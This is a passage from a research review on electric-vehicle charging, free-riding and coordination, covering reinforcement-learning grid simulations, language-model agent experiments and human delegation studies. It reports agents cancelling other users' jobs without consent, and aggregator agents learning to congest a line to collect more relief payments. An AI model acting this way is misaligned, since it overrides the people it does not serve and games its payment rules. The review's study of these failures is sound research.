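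The reward in the centralised-training study also penalises each car at every step for the charge its battery still lacks, which gives it a reason to charge early. A car that does so gets all the benefit of a fuller battery but pays only part of the cost of the higher price, so some incentive to overuse the early hours may remain. Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues write down the joint optimisation problem but don't report its solution, so the size of any resulting loss is unknown.

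### Homes that respond to a national price

Most households don't pay a price that depends on their own transformer's load. Real-time tariffs follow the wholesale price, which reflects demand across a whole country or region. In *The overlooked price feedback*, Hirth (2026) simulated 100 German homes on such a tariff, half of them with solar panels and up to half with a 4 kW battery. Each home calculates the schedule that minimises its own bill, with perfect knowledge of future prices, rather than learning one. Hirth measured the average load in the busiest 1 percent of hours instead of modelling a transformer limit.

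When half the homes had batteries and prices stayed fixed, this peak was 83 percent higher than without batteries. When Hirth let the batteries' charging affect the wholesale price, the peak was 6 percent lower than without them. When half the homes had electric cars instead of batteries, letting charging affect the price reduced the increase in the peak from 324 percent to 24 percent.

Earlier studies missed this effect. Hirth reviewed 18 simulations of home batteries and found that almost all reported new peaks, but none let prices respond to the batteries. Studies of electric cars have also assumed that charging doesn't affect prices. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) lists a simulation of 400 Massachusetts households on a time-of-use tariff. Once half the households had electric cars, the shadow peak was 60 percent higher than the old evening peak.

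A single battery barely affects the wholesale price, but in Hirth's model, batteries in 190,000 identical neighbourhoods together raise the price in the cheapest hours until other hours are just as attractive, so charging spreads out. This prevents new peaks in a neighbourhood only if its homes resemble those elsewhere. When Hirth concentrated the batteries in fewer neighbourhoods, the new peaks returned. *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new* (2026) finds that the part of the peak caused by charging grows with the square root of local battery energy, so quadrupling the storage doubles it.

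On a street with unusually many batteries, the wholesale price doesn't reflect that the local transformer is at capacity. A household that limited its grid use would relieve the transformer without saving money, so the conditions for free-riding remain.

### Chasing the cheap hour

Hirth's favourable result also assumes that electricity retailers correctly anticipate what the batteries will do. Under real-time pricing, an auction sets prices a day ahead, and these prices don't change when households respond. Identical batteries can charge equally well in two hours that cost the same, but if one hour becomes slightly cheaper, they all charge then. Once retailers anticipate this shift, that hour becomes the most expensive, and charging shifts back.

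The same thing can happen on the ten-home street. Suppose ten identical chargers choose between starting at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. by comparing the previous night's prices, which rise with load. On Monday all ten start at 11 p.m. and push up the price at that hour. On Tuesday they all start at 1 a.m., and on Wednesday they return to 11 p.m. The transformer carries an extra 70 kW every night, even though the chargers respond to the price as intended.

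This *oscillation* occurs because the price signal is a day old and every charger applies the same rule to it. If each charger in the busier slot instead moved with a probability of one in five, the expected number starting at 11 p.m. would fall from ten to eight, then to about six and then to five, and would stay close to an even split. According to Hirth, differences between batteries also help, because the batteries then don't all switch at once. A retailer that controls the batteries directly avoids the problem because it can carry out its planned schedule.

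*Decentralised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* (Marinescu, Dusparic and colleagues, 2014) describes the same endless loop, in which learning agents keep moving together to a new charging time. This is a coordination failure, because any one agent would pay less if it kept its old time while the others moved.

### Network penalties and shared rewards

Marinescu and colleagues gave agents controlling 90 cars in a neighbourhood of 230 homes a demand forecast and a second objective. The agents earned a reward for charging when demand was low and a penalty for charging when it was high. Their schedule scored 92 percent against a centrally planned optimum. The score is lenient because it divides the error in each time slot by the total number of cars. If the best plan has 12 cars charging in a slot and 20 actually charge, that slot still scores 91 percent.

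*Decentralized Smart Charging of Large-Scale EVs Using Adaptive Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zafar, Féraud and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger penalty. An agent normally earns 1 minus the price, which lies between 0 and 1, but its reward becomes −1 if a nearby line is overloaded or the voltage is too low. The software randomly picks which cars to ask for relief, so that the burden is shared fairly. In networks with 55 and 10,175 cars, the trained agents never broke the current or voltage limits, while cars that charged on arrival did. For the 55 cars, Zafar and colleagues also computed a central optimum with perfect solar forecasts, and they describe the agents' costs as near-optimal.

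These agents don't face a dilemma, because they can't gain by overloading a line. Charging earns at least 0 on a healthy network and −1 on a stressed one. In the early-evening game, where a delay costs the owner a net $0.10, a $0.90 penalty in the reward would make the agent $0.80 better off by delaying. But the owner would still lose $0.10, because the penalty isn't on the bill. If agents cooperate under such a reward, they have learned what the designer wanted, so the result isn't evidence of what bill-minimising agents would do. The test would be fair only if the tariff included the same charge.

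*Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) simulates three buildings that each earn a reward for indoor comfort and share a cost whenever their combined consumption exceeds a cap. In one test run, the excess was 25.42 kilowatt-hours when the buildings split responsibility equally and 23.78 when their shares were learned. The two buildings that took on more responsibility had been overcooled, so using less electricity made them more comfortable. The result therefore doesn't show whether a building would give up comfort to reduce the shared cost.

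*Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera, 2026) describes its agents as self-interested, but their observations and rewards include system-wide indicators such as grid congestion. Agents trained separately reached 91.7 percent of the coordination score of a fully centralised system. This shows that decentralised agents can pursue a grid objective well when given one.

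*Profit Maximization for Electric Vehicle Charging Stations Using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Chiu and Tsai, 2025) models charging stations that belong to one operator and all receive the total profit as their reward. The model leaves network limits to the grid operator. The paper's improved version of QMIX, a method that combines the agents' individual value estimates into one for the team, earned 5.3 and 12.7 percent more than standard QMIX in two regions. Both versions used the shared reward, so the comparison doesn't show how competing stations would behave.

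### The closest tests of selfish agents

*PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained independent agents only on their own profit in five simulated electricity markets. In one, 1,200 Belgian households with solar panels and batteries trade with each other every 15 minutes. A single household that charged at midday and sold in the evening gained about €1.13 a day. The gain disappeared once about 210 to 240 households did the same, because their trades raised the midday price and lowered the evening price. As in a congestion game, crowding reduced the profits of the agents who caused it, which gave them a reason to spread out.

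In another market, where a network operator paid aggregators to relieve congestion, agents clearly harmed a shared line. They learned to schedule charging that made the line more congested, so that the operator needed more relief. With 24 aggregators, the share of periods in which the operator bought relief rose from 5.0 to 18.7 percent. The effect largely disappeared when the operator excluded this extra charging when it calculated how much relief it needed. The agents were overusing a common-pool resource for private gain, but a flawed payment rule gave them the incentive.

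Pan and colleagues also compare selfish learners with joint strategies, but in their study cooperation benefits sellers at the expense of electricity buyers. In a market for reserve power, 66 generators that raised their prices together would earn an extra £9.05 million a day, while the selfish learners gained only £0.56 to £3.69 million.

The table groups the simulations by what their agents are rewarded for.

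| Reward | Study | Size | Capacity limit | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own charging cost | Rate and colleagues | 20 cars | Cap on cars charging at once | Greedy program, other learners | PPO slightly ahead of LinTS at 20–30% capacity |
| Own bill and battery level | Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues | 3–20 cars | Price rises with load | Independent critics | 9.1% lower cost with centralised critics |
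| Own bill (no learning) | Hirth | 100 homes | None; peak measured | No batteries | Peak +83% with fixed prices, −6% with responsive prices |
| Own profit | Pan and colleagues | 24 aggregators | Line and voltage limits | No learners | Relief bought in 18.7% of periods, up from 5.0% |
| Own goal plus demand penalty | Marinescu and colleagues | 90 cars | Penalty at high demand | Central optimum | 92% score |
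| Own bill plus network penalty | Zafar and colleagues | 55 and 10,175 cars | Penalty for overloads and poor voltage | Charging on arrival; central optimum (55 cars) | No limits broken |
| Own comfort plus shared cost | *Who Bears the Burden?* | 3 buildings | Cap on combined load | Equal cost shares | Excess down from 25.42 to 23.78 kWh |
| Own return plus grid indicators | Salazar-Peña and colleagues | 34-node network | Congestion indicators | Fully centralised system | 91.7% of its coordination score |
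| Total profit | Jiang and colleagues | One operator's stations | None | Standard QMIX | 5.3% and 12.7% more profit |

None of these studies trains purely selfish agents and also measures how much worse they do than the best joint plan for the network. The studies that calculate this plan add a penalty to the agents' reward, and those with purely selfish rewards either don't calculate it or do so only for sellers. Researchers could do both with existing methods by removing the penalty from Zafar and colleagues' 55-car study, keeping its calculation of the best joint plan, and recording both the owners' bills and the overloads.

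### Simulated users, networks and objectives

Simulated drivers are more predictable than real ones. Marinescu and colleagues assume that every car travels 50 kilometres a day and can charge between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. In Rate and colleagues' model, arrival times vary, but every driver wants the same 80 percent charge. Neither model includes drivers who override the software or change its settings after a night of poor charging.

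The networks are simple too. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Energy Networks* (Keren, Essayeh and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies of home energy management typically assume the grid can meet any household demand, which removes the shared limit that free-riding would strain. Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues ignore all household consumption except car charging, so there is no evening peak in other demand for the cars to avoid.

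At one session a night, a charger would need 27 years to complete the 10,000 training sessions in that study. It would therefore have to be trained in simulation, and its behaviour in a real home would reflect the simulator's simplifications.

Researchers also choose the agents' objectives. *AutoB2G* (2026), which simulates eight buildings on a low-voltage feeder, gives voltage a weight of 10,000 in its reward and comfort a weight of 1. Voltage and comfort are measured in different units, so the ratio is less extreme than it looks, but residents might choose different weights.

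## Experiments with language-model agents that serve different users

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a description of the situation and chooses actions, often by operating other software. It gets its personal objective in words, such as "have the car at 80 percent by 7 a.m. and keep the bill down", whereas the agents in grid simulations learn from a numerical reward. Language-model agents need no training for the task, so researchers can put many of them in an invented setting, give each a different user and see how they share a scarce resource. None of the experiments described here uses an electricity network.

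### One agent each, or one agent for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares two ways of serving a group of users who each have their own goal. In a team, each user has their own agent, and only some teams could exchange messages. With a coordinator, a single agent receives everybody's requests. Nobody gives the agents a common goal. The study covers 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

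In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers run computing jobs overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the units providers use to measure a language model's output. In one four-person scenario, Nadia needs 40 results for a launch review on Monday, Viktor wants ten experiments for a paper, Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa says her work can wait until Friday. Together they need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically, and any agent can cancel any job.

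Only finished work counts in this scenario. If the agents do nothing, the jobs run at their planned speeds and use about 320,000 tokens a minute. The budget then runs out after little more than five hours, when most of the jobs are only a third done.

Averaged over 25 such scenarios, the coordinators achieved 64 percent of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5, teams that could talk achieved 30 percent, and silent teams achieved 7 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32, 12 and 2 percent, respectively.

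Many agents in the larger teams never acted. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66 percent took at least one action during the night, but in teams of sixteen only 10 percent did. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82 to 25 percent. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so their size may not explain the whole drop. Lower participation, later starts and more spending on jobs that never finished were associated with lower scores.

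This result resembles Olson's prediction that people in large groups contribute less, except that his free-riders gain by doing nothing and these agents' users usually didn't. Suppose the other three agents in the four-person scenario stay idle. Nadia's agent could pause 25 of her 40 jobs and run the other 15 at four times the planned speed. Under the scenario's rules, those 15 would finish in under four hours, before the budget ran out. If her agent does nothing, she gets no results. This failure is *inaction*, in which an agent doesn't take a step that would help its own user. Some agents may also have free-ridden by keeping all their jobs running in the hope that others would cut theirs, but the published results don't separate free-riding from inaction.

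Other agents engaged in *interference*, in which one agent undoes what another is doing for its user. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back somebody else's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times a night on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times a night, and Opus 5 agents never did. Nights with interference usually ended with a higher group score than other nights in the same scenario, though that does little for a user whose job was cancelled.

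### What helped the teams

Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent that directs the others and has no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in another it could only advise. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every team size. When the instructions also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

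However, some of the lead's advantage over the coordinator may come from a difference in the wording of their instructions. Every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone".

In the second setting, a queue for software fixes, four users each want a fix approved before a release deadline, but there isn't time to test all four. Teams captured 81 percent (Opus 5) and 78 percent (Sonnet 5) of the value of the best feasible plan, compared with 92 and 93 percent for the coordinators. Teams using either model captured 97 percent when every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead announced at the start which fix to drop. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead.

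In the third setting, agents call a fully booked clinic on behalf of urgent patients. Getting a patient seen in time means moving someone else's routine appointment and rebooking it. Opus 5 teams did this for 70.5 percent of patients, compared with 84.3 percent for their coordinators. Sonnet 5 teams did it for 65.3 percent, compared with 74.2 percent for their coordinators. When they failed, Sonnet 5 agents mostly offered the patient an alternative, such as a waiting list, while Opus 5 agents mostly booked a later day.

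These agents asked for too little on behalf of their own patients, which is the opposite of overusing a shared resource. A purely selfish agent would have taken the slot. The teams' success rates rose to 95.3 and 91.8 percent when agents were also told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call.

The last setting involves shared food orders and bookings in which one person makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In 65 to 77 percent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against it. The agent that placed the order was almost always sent the request, but had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of runs. When a simple software check blocked the order until the agent had read its messages,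 73.1 percent of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 45.5 percent when they were rerun without the check.

The right remedy depended on the setting. In the food orders, letting only a lead place the order did no better than a rerun.

### Nine agents and two servers

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies a problem much closer to the overnight charging game. Each agent has one job to finish before a deadline and must choose between two servers. Server A can complete six jobs per round and server B two. Excess jobs enter a lottery, and the losers have to try again. Each agent's instructions are to complete its own job.

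In the main test, nine agents had one round left. Server A had just recovered from a failure, and all nine saw the same correct record that it was working again. Four of the five models sent nearly every job to A. That finished about six jobs and left B idle, although the two servers together could have completed eight.

To apply the test for free-riding, suppose eight agents choose A. A ninth that joins them has a six-in-nine (67 percent) chance of finishing its job, but would be certain to finish at B. It would therefore gain by switching to B, and the group would complete seven jobs instead of six.

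A second agent would also gain by moving to B, since its chance at A is now 75 percent and B still has a free place. A third would not, because it would be one of three agents competing for two places at B, with a 67 percent chance there against 86 percent at A. Selfish agents that worked this out would settle with seven at A and two at B, which completes eight jobs, the most that capacity allows. This split requires no agent to sacrifice anything for the group, so sending all nine jobs to A is a coordination failure.

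The agents couldn't see each other's choices, so a perfect split would have taken some luck. If each agent chose A at random with the same probability, the group would do best at about 74 percent, completing an average of 7.40 jobs. Selfish agents choosing at random would settle on 81 percent and complete an average of 7.29. Selfishness would therefore lose the group about 0.1 jobs, while making identical choices lost it 1.4.

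Telling the agents that nine of them remained didn't fix the problem, and Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, made the opposite mistake by sending about two thirds of its jobs to the smaller server, and it completed 4.88 jobs.

### A number with no instructions

Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1 without saying how to use it. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight.

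| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Groups with matching numbers and groups with different numbers received the same set of numbers overall, and agents chose A about equally often in both. Sol, for example, sent 160 of 216 jobs to A when the numbers matched and 158 when they differed. The groups differed in which agents made the same choice together. In another test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 but usually did when it was higher, so a group with different numbers split between A and B without discussion.

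The method doesn't work for every model. Haiku kept choosing A, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna improved too little to rule out chance. Haiku did better with an explicit rule that told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and all others to choose A. Both Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. A vaguer rule, which let agents with higher numbers choose freely, made Luna do worse because too many of those agents chose B.

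Crowding also did no harm when there was enough capacity or time. The avoidable loss disappeared when six jobs were left instead of nine, or when there was one more round before the deadline.

In a separate test without a server failure, Luna agents could see how many jobs each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose A, then the ten left waiting moved to B, and the eight still waiting after that went back to A. Chargers that react to yesterday's prices oscillate in the same way.

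### Seven small models and too few slots

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete repeatedly for one to six slots. Johnson used language models that are tiny by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters, so that they could run on a device without an internet connection.

The models didn't read instructions or reason about the game. Each received a list of how many agents had tried to get a slot in recent rounds and predicted the next number. The experiment's software turned this into a probability P that there would be enough slots. An agent's chance of trying for one was then

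p × P + (1 − p) × (1 − P)

where p is the agent's disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and one with p = 0 does the opposite. If P is 0.8, the first tries 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent.

Johnson compared five kinds of population, ranging from identical agents that flipped a weighted coin to agents that ran different models, adjusted p by trial and error and formed groups with others of similar disposition. When slots were scarce, the coin-flippers overloaded the system least. When slots were plentiful, the more complex populations brought overload close to zero. The advantage shifted to the more complex populations at about one slot for every two agents, and tests with 11 and 15 agents gave a similar crossover. Johnson suggests that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should use identical cheap software, while one with five stations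 should invest in varied models that learn.

That advice needs care because Johnson set each coin-flipper's chance of trying for a slot to the number of slots divided by the number of agents, so attempts matched capacity on average. Cheap software in a real car wouldn't have that ratio. Even with it, seven coin-flippers would overload two slots in about 32 percent of rounds.

The payoffs also rule out free-riding, so the failures are coordination failures by design. If demand fits the capacity, agents that tried for a slot score +1 and agents that held back score −1. If demand exceeds the capacity, the scores are reversed. An agent in an overloaded round would therefore never have scored lower by holding back. It would have gained 2 points if the others still overloaded the system without it, and scored −1 either way if they didn't. Free-riding requires restraint to leave the individual worse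 off, but here restraint earns a point exactly when the system is overloaded.

The same payoffs change the meaning of Johnson's finding that some individuals profit while the system fails. With a single slot, the system was overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds, yet one type of agent won 84.2 percent of the time. Agents win an overloaded round by staying away, so most of these wins went to agents that didn't get the slot, which in car charging would mean the car wasn't charged.

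### Games in which free-riding pays

Other researchers have tested language models in games where an agent does gain by free-riding. In Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens of play money and decides how many to put into a common pool, which grows by 60 percent and is split equally among its members. With all seven in one pool, a contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to its contributor, so an agent always earns more in that round by keeping the token. But each agent ends the round with 32 tokens if all contribute everything, and 20 if nobody contributes anything.

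Agents could also choose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without this option. The table shows the average contribution and the share of decisions that were free-riding, defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
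| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The written reasoning from o1-mini described free-riding as the best way to maximise personal gain when nobody can impose sanctions. But the results for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning each come from a single run, and o3-mini with medium reasoning never free-rode. The prompts gave the agents no goal, so the experiment measured what the models do by default.

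In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and told each one to maximise its own points. In their three-player public-goods game, a player who contributes gives up 1 point, and everyone, including the contributor, receives half a point. Contributing therefore leaves a player half a point worse off whatever the others do, but all three gain if all contribute. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always refused to cooperate in this and three other one-round dilemmas, which is free-riding by the strictest test. Models that answered without extended reasoning did the same, so reasoning can't be the only cause.

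GPT-4o never free-rode in the 2025 game but did so about 80 percent of the time in the second game, which lasted only one round, had no sanctions and included an instruction to act selfishly. A model's tendency to cooperate depends heavily on the set-up.

Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that could make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. The results are on a scale from 0 (nobody cooperates) to 100 (everybody does). The last column shows the results when simulated users kept switching to the models that scored best.

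| Added rule | How it works | Result | After switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round, no agreements | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation | New partners each round, whose past moves are visible | 23–32 | not measured |
| Repetition | Same partners for many rounds | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party choose for them | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments tied to their actions | 80 | 100 |

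A contract of this kind resembles paying a household for each evening its car waits to charge. A mediator resembles a company that schedules charging for every owner who signs up and bases its plan on how many do. Repetition should also suit neighbours, because they keep dealing with each other. But players in the experiment could see exactly what each partner had done, and a transformer reading doesn't show what each household did.

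The benchmark also includes a Stag Hunt, in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better outcome. This was a coordination failure, because neither model could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner.

### When users choose selfish or collective agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied larger groups of assistants acting for different users. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies in plain language and then turned them into code. The researchers requested a selfish strategy in half the instructions and one that served the group in the other half. The programs received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round, much as a utility measures the total load on a transformer.

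The wording made a large difference. In a public-goods game, selfish strategies cooperated in 8 to 14 percent of the situations tested, and collective strategies in 39 to 68 percent. Welfare generally fell as the share of selfish strategies in a group grew, though Gemini's selfish strategies still did fairly well in this game.

Willis and colleagues also simulated users copying the settings of others who earn more. The percentages below show where the group's total welfare falls between the worst and best possible totals.

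| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
| Disaster avoided only if half contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Shared stock that regrows | 91% | 15% |

In the groups of 64, only 9 to 19 percent of users still had a collective assistant at the end. Small groups did better partly because some consisted entirely of cooperators, who earned so much that other users copied their choice of assistant. Olson also argued that small groups have an advantage, but for different reasons. The effect here depends on users knowing how well others are doing and being free to switch assistants, and car-charger owners rarely know their neighbours' electricity bills.

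### A shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known commons experiment with language models. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see the results and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time and each catches 120 tons in a year, but if each takes 20 tons in the first month, no fish are left. There are two other versions, one with a pasture and one with a river.

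GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models in the study, but it sustained the resource for the full year in only 53.3 percent of runs. Many of the others destroyed it in the first month.

The agents do have an incentive to free-ride. If four agents each take 20 tons and the fifth takes 10, the 10 tons it leaves grow to 20, and it would have to catch half of them next month to recover what it gave up. But the agents' main problem seems to have been arithmetic. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch with no group involved, even the best picked a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Adding a sentence that gave the sustainable limit and the consequences of everybody exceeding it made the resource last four months longer on average. The sentence didn't change what anyone could gain by overfishing, so ignorance of the consequences must explain much of the damage.

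In a test closer to free-riding, a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents that had been fishing together for three months. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, and catches became much less equal. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. Conversation also helped in the original groups, where agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22 percent more than those that could.

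More recent agents can find the sustainable catch without any discussion. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), which prompts agents to work out their roles and whether they are competing for a resource, all five choose 10 tons in the first month. But a fair share is obvious when agents are identical, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that everyone in GovSim has the same role and the same right to fish. A fair share is less obvious for homes with different cars and working hours.

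### Classifying the failures

The table gives the label that best fits each result. The software queue is the hardest to label. One user has to lose even under the best plan, so the agent that should give way can't gain by doing so. But the agents improved once they knew the priorities, even though what they stood to gain hadn't changed.

| Setting | What went wrong | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Shared token budget | Most agents in large teams never acted | Inaction |
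| Shared token budget, GPT and Qwen | Agents cancelled other users' jobs | Interference |
| Software queue | Less valuable fixes went first | Closest to coordination failure |
| Clinic | Agents didn't insist on a slot for their own patient | Inaction |
| Shared orders | Agents overrode requests or ordered before reading them | Interference |
| Two servers | Agents crowded one server and underused the other | Coordination failure |
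| Seven models, few slots | Too many agents tried at once | Coordination failure |
| One-round public-goods game | Agents kept their points | Free-riding |
| Repeated public-goods game, o1 models | Agents contributed little or nothing | Free-riding |
| Shared lake | Agents overfished | Mostly miscalculation |
| Shared lake with a greedy newcomer | One agent exploited the others' restraint | Free-riding |

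Free-riding was clear in experiments where researchers designed the payoffs to reward it, and clearest where they also told the agents to be selfish. In the more realistic office tasks, agents more often neglected their own users or interfered with each other.

### From invented settings to a real street

These experiments are useful for showing that something can happen and for isolating its cause. Ezaki and colleagues could give two sets of groups exactly the same prompts, arranged differently, which would be impossible with ten households. They could therefore show that the arrangement alone changed the result.

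The percentages are much less likely to carry over. *Worse Together* chose scenarios in which demand exceeded supply, and it assigned the values behind the scores, so the gap between 30 and 64 percent doesn't predict how often real agents will fail. Language models judged whether an agent had consented to losing its job, and nobody checked those judgements against human ones. The same model can also give different results from one week to the next. In repeated runs of an identical test, Luna sent between 27 and 52 percent of its jobs to server A.

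A charger also doesn't need a language model to charge when electricity is cheap. More likely, a household assistant would adjust the charger's settings after talking with the owner. The assistant's behaviour would depend on what the owner said and on the tariff, and most of these experiments used artificial versions of both.

The crowding at server A is the finding most likely to transfer, because it requires only identical software, identical information and limited capacity. It is harder to say whether household assistants would free-ride on a transformer. Researchers could test this by giving the same models both of the street's charging problems. In the early evening, owners lose more by waiting than they save, while at night they lose nothing by waiting. If the agents charged immediately in the evening but spread out at night, they would be responding to their owners' incentives. If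 they crowded together in both cases, researchers would probably have to give them different start times before they could tell whether a different price was also needed.

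## Experiments on the objectives people give their agents

The prediction that chargers will free-ride assumes that their owners want only the lowest bill. Some owners might let charging start later to reduce the load on their street's transformer if the software offered that choice. Researchers have tested the assumption with social dilemma games rather than chargers. Some participants set up an agent to play, others make the same decisions themselves, and the researchers compare the results.

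### Programming a car's air conditioning

Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch ran five such experiments with 1,225 volunteers for *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines* (2019). They found that acting through machines made people less selfish. They had expected the opposite because of earlier work on human go-betweens, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019).

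Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played in groups of four. Each participant's simulated car stopped ten times, and at each stop the air conditioning could be left on for comfort or turned off to save energy. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player did better with the air conditioning on, but all four did better if everyone turned it off. Half the participants decided at each stop, and half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed the car turned the air conditioning off significantly more often, regardless of how selfish or selfless they considered themselves.

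Carne summarises the other four experiments in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*. Programming made the immediate reward less prominent in people's thinking. People still cooperated more when they could reprogram the car during the game, and they adjusted their programs to how the others behaved. People also cooperated more when programming in the last experiment, which used an abstract game without cars. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* later confirmed that people cooperate more when they program a vehicle in advance.

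### A target that the group can miss

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used a threshold game in which six players start with 40 units of money each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reach 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90 percent chance that they all lose it.

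If everyone gives 2 units a round, the group reaches the target and each player keeps 20. A player who gives nothing keeps 40 if the others make up the difference, but only 4 on average if they don't. If nobody else contributes, a player can't reach the target and does best by giving nothing too. The game therefore combines a temptation to free-ride with the coordination problem of a Stag Hunt.

Some participants picked one of five ready-made agents, labelled only with letters. Three of these gave a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4 units). A "reciprocal" agent contributed only if the other five had together given at least 10 units in the previous round, and a "compensator" only if they had given 10 or less. Other participants configured their own agent by setting its first contribution, a threshold, and what to give when the others' contributions were above, at or below that threshold.

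| How people played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Through a ready-made agent | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Through an agent they configured | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people alongside three agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |

These numbers are too small to show that delegation helps. Even with the two delegating conditions combined, a gap this large in their favour would occur by chance about one time in six. In addition, the groups that played directly came from an earlier experiment.

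Only 8 percent of the 48 people who configured an agent made one that never contributed. About 31 percent had their agent give 2 units every round. Another 41 percent chose some form of compensating strategy, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues regard as mostly selfish because such players let others contribute and do no more than necessary.

Agents that compensate for each other's shortfalls can also miss the target as a group. Suppose all six give 2 units in the first round, and in each later round give 4 if the other five gave less than 10 in the previous round and nothing otherwise. The group contributes 12 units in the first round and then alternates between 0 and 24. It finishes with 108 units and misses the target, although every agent was willing to contribute. If chargers all respond to the previous night's load, their total load can alternate between high and low in the same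 way.

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment with 460 people in groups of four. Groups that missed the target of 80 units faced only a 50 percent risk of losing everything. If nobody contributed, players therefore kept an average of 20 units each, the same as if they had all contributed equally to reach the target.

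People who delegated contributed in more rounds than those who played directly, but their groups did not succeed more often. When players could give 0, 2 or 4 units, delegating groups gave an average of 92 units in the first game, which was more than the target required, and success rates were similar with and without delegation. When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, 91 percent of the groups that played directly reached the target, a significantly higher share than among groups that delegated. Delegation also left group members with more unequal amounts. Owners had made their delegates willing to contribute, so the delegates' main problem was poor coordination.

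### Why deciding in advance might matter

A driver who is hot at a red light feels the benefit of air conditioning immediately. Someone who programs the car beforehand has to choose one rule for every stop, which may lead them to ask what would be reasonable in general. On this explanation, when people decide matters more than whether a machine acts for them.

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, in *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*, tested this with 145 people who received unfair offers of 2 or 3 lottery tickets out of 20. Participants who responded directly accepted 53 percent of the offers. The figure was 37 percent for those who programmed an agent and 38 percent for those who gave the same instructions to a human representative. In a further test, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People’s Interests Are Represented*,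 had people decide in advance without any representative, and they too accepted fewer unfair offers.

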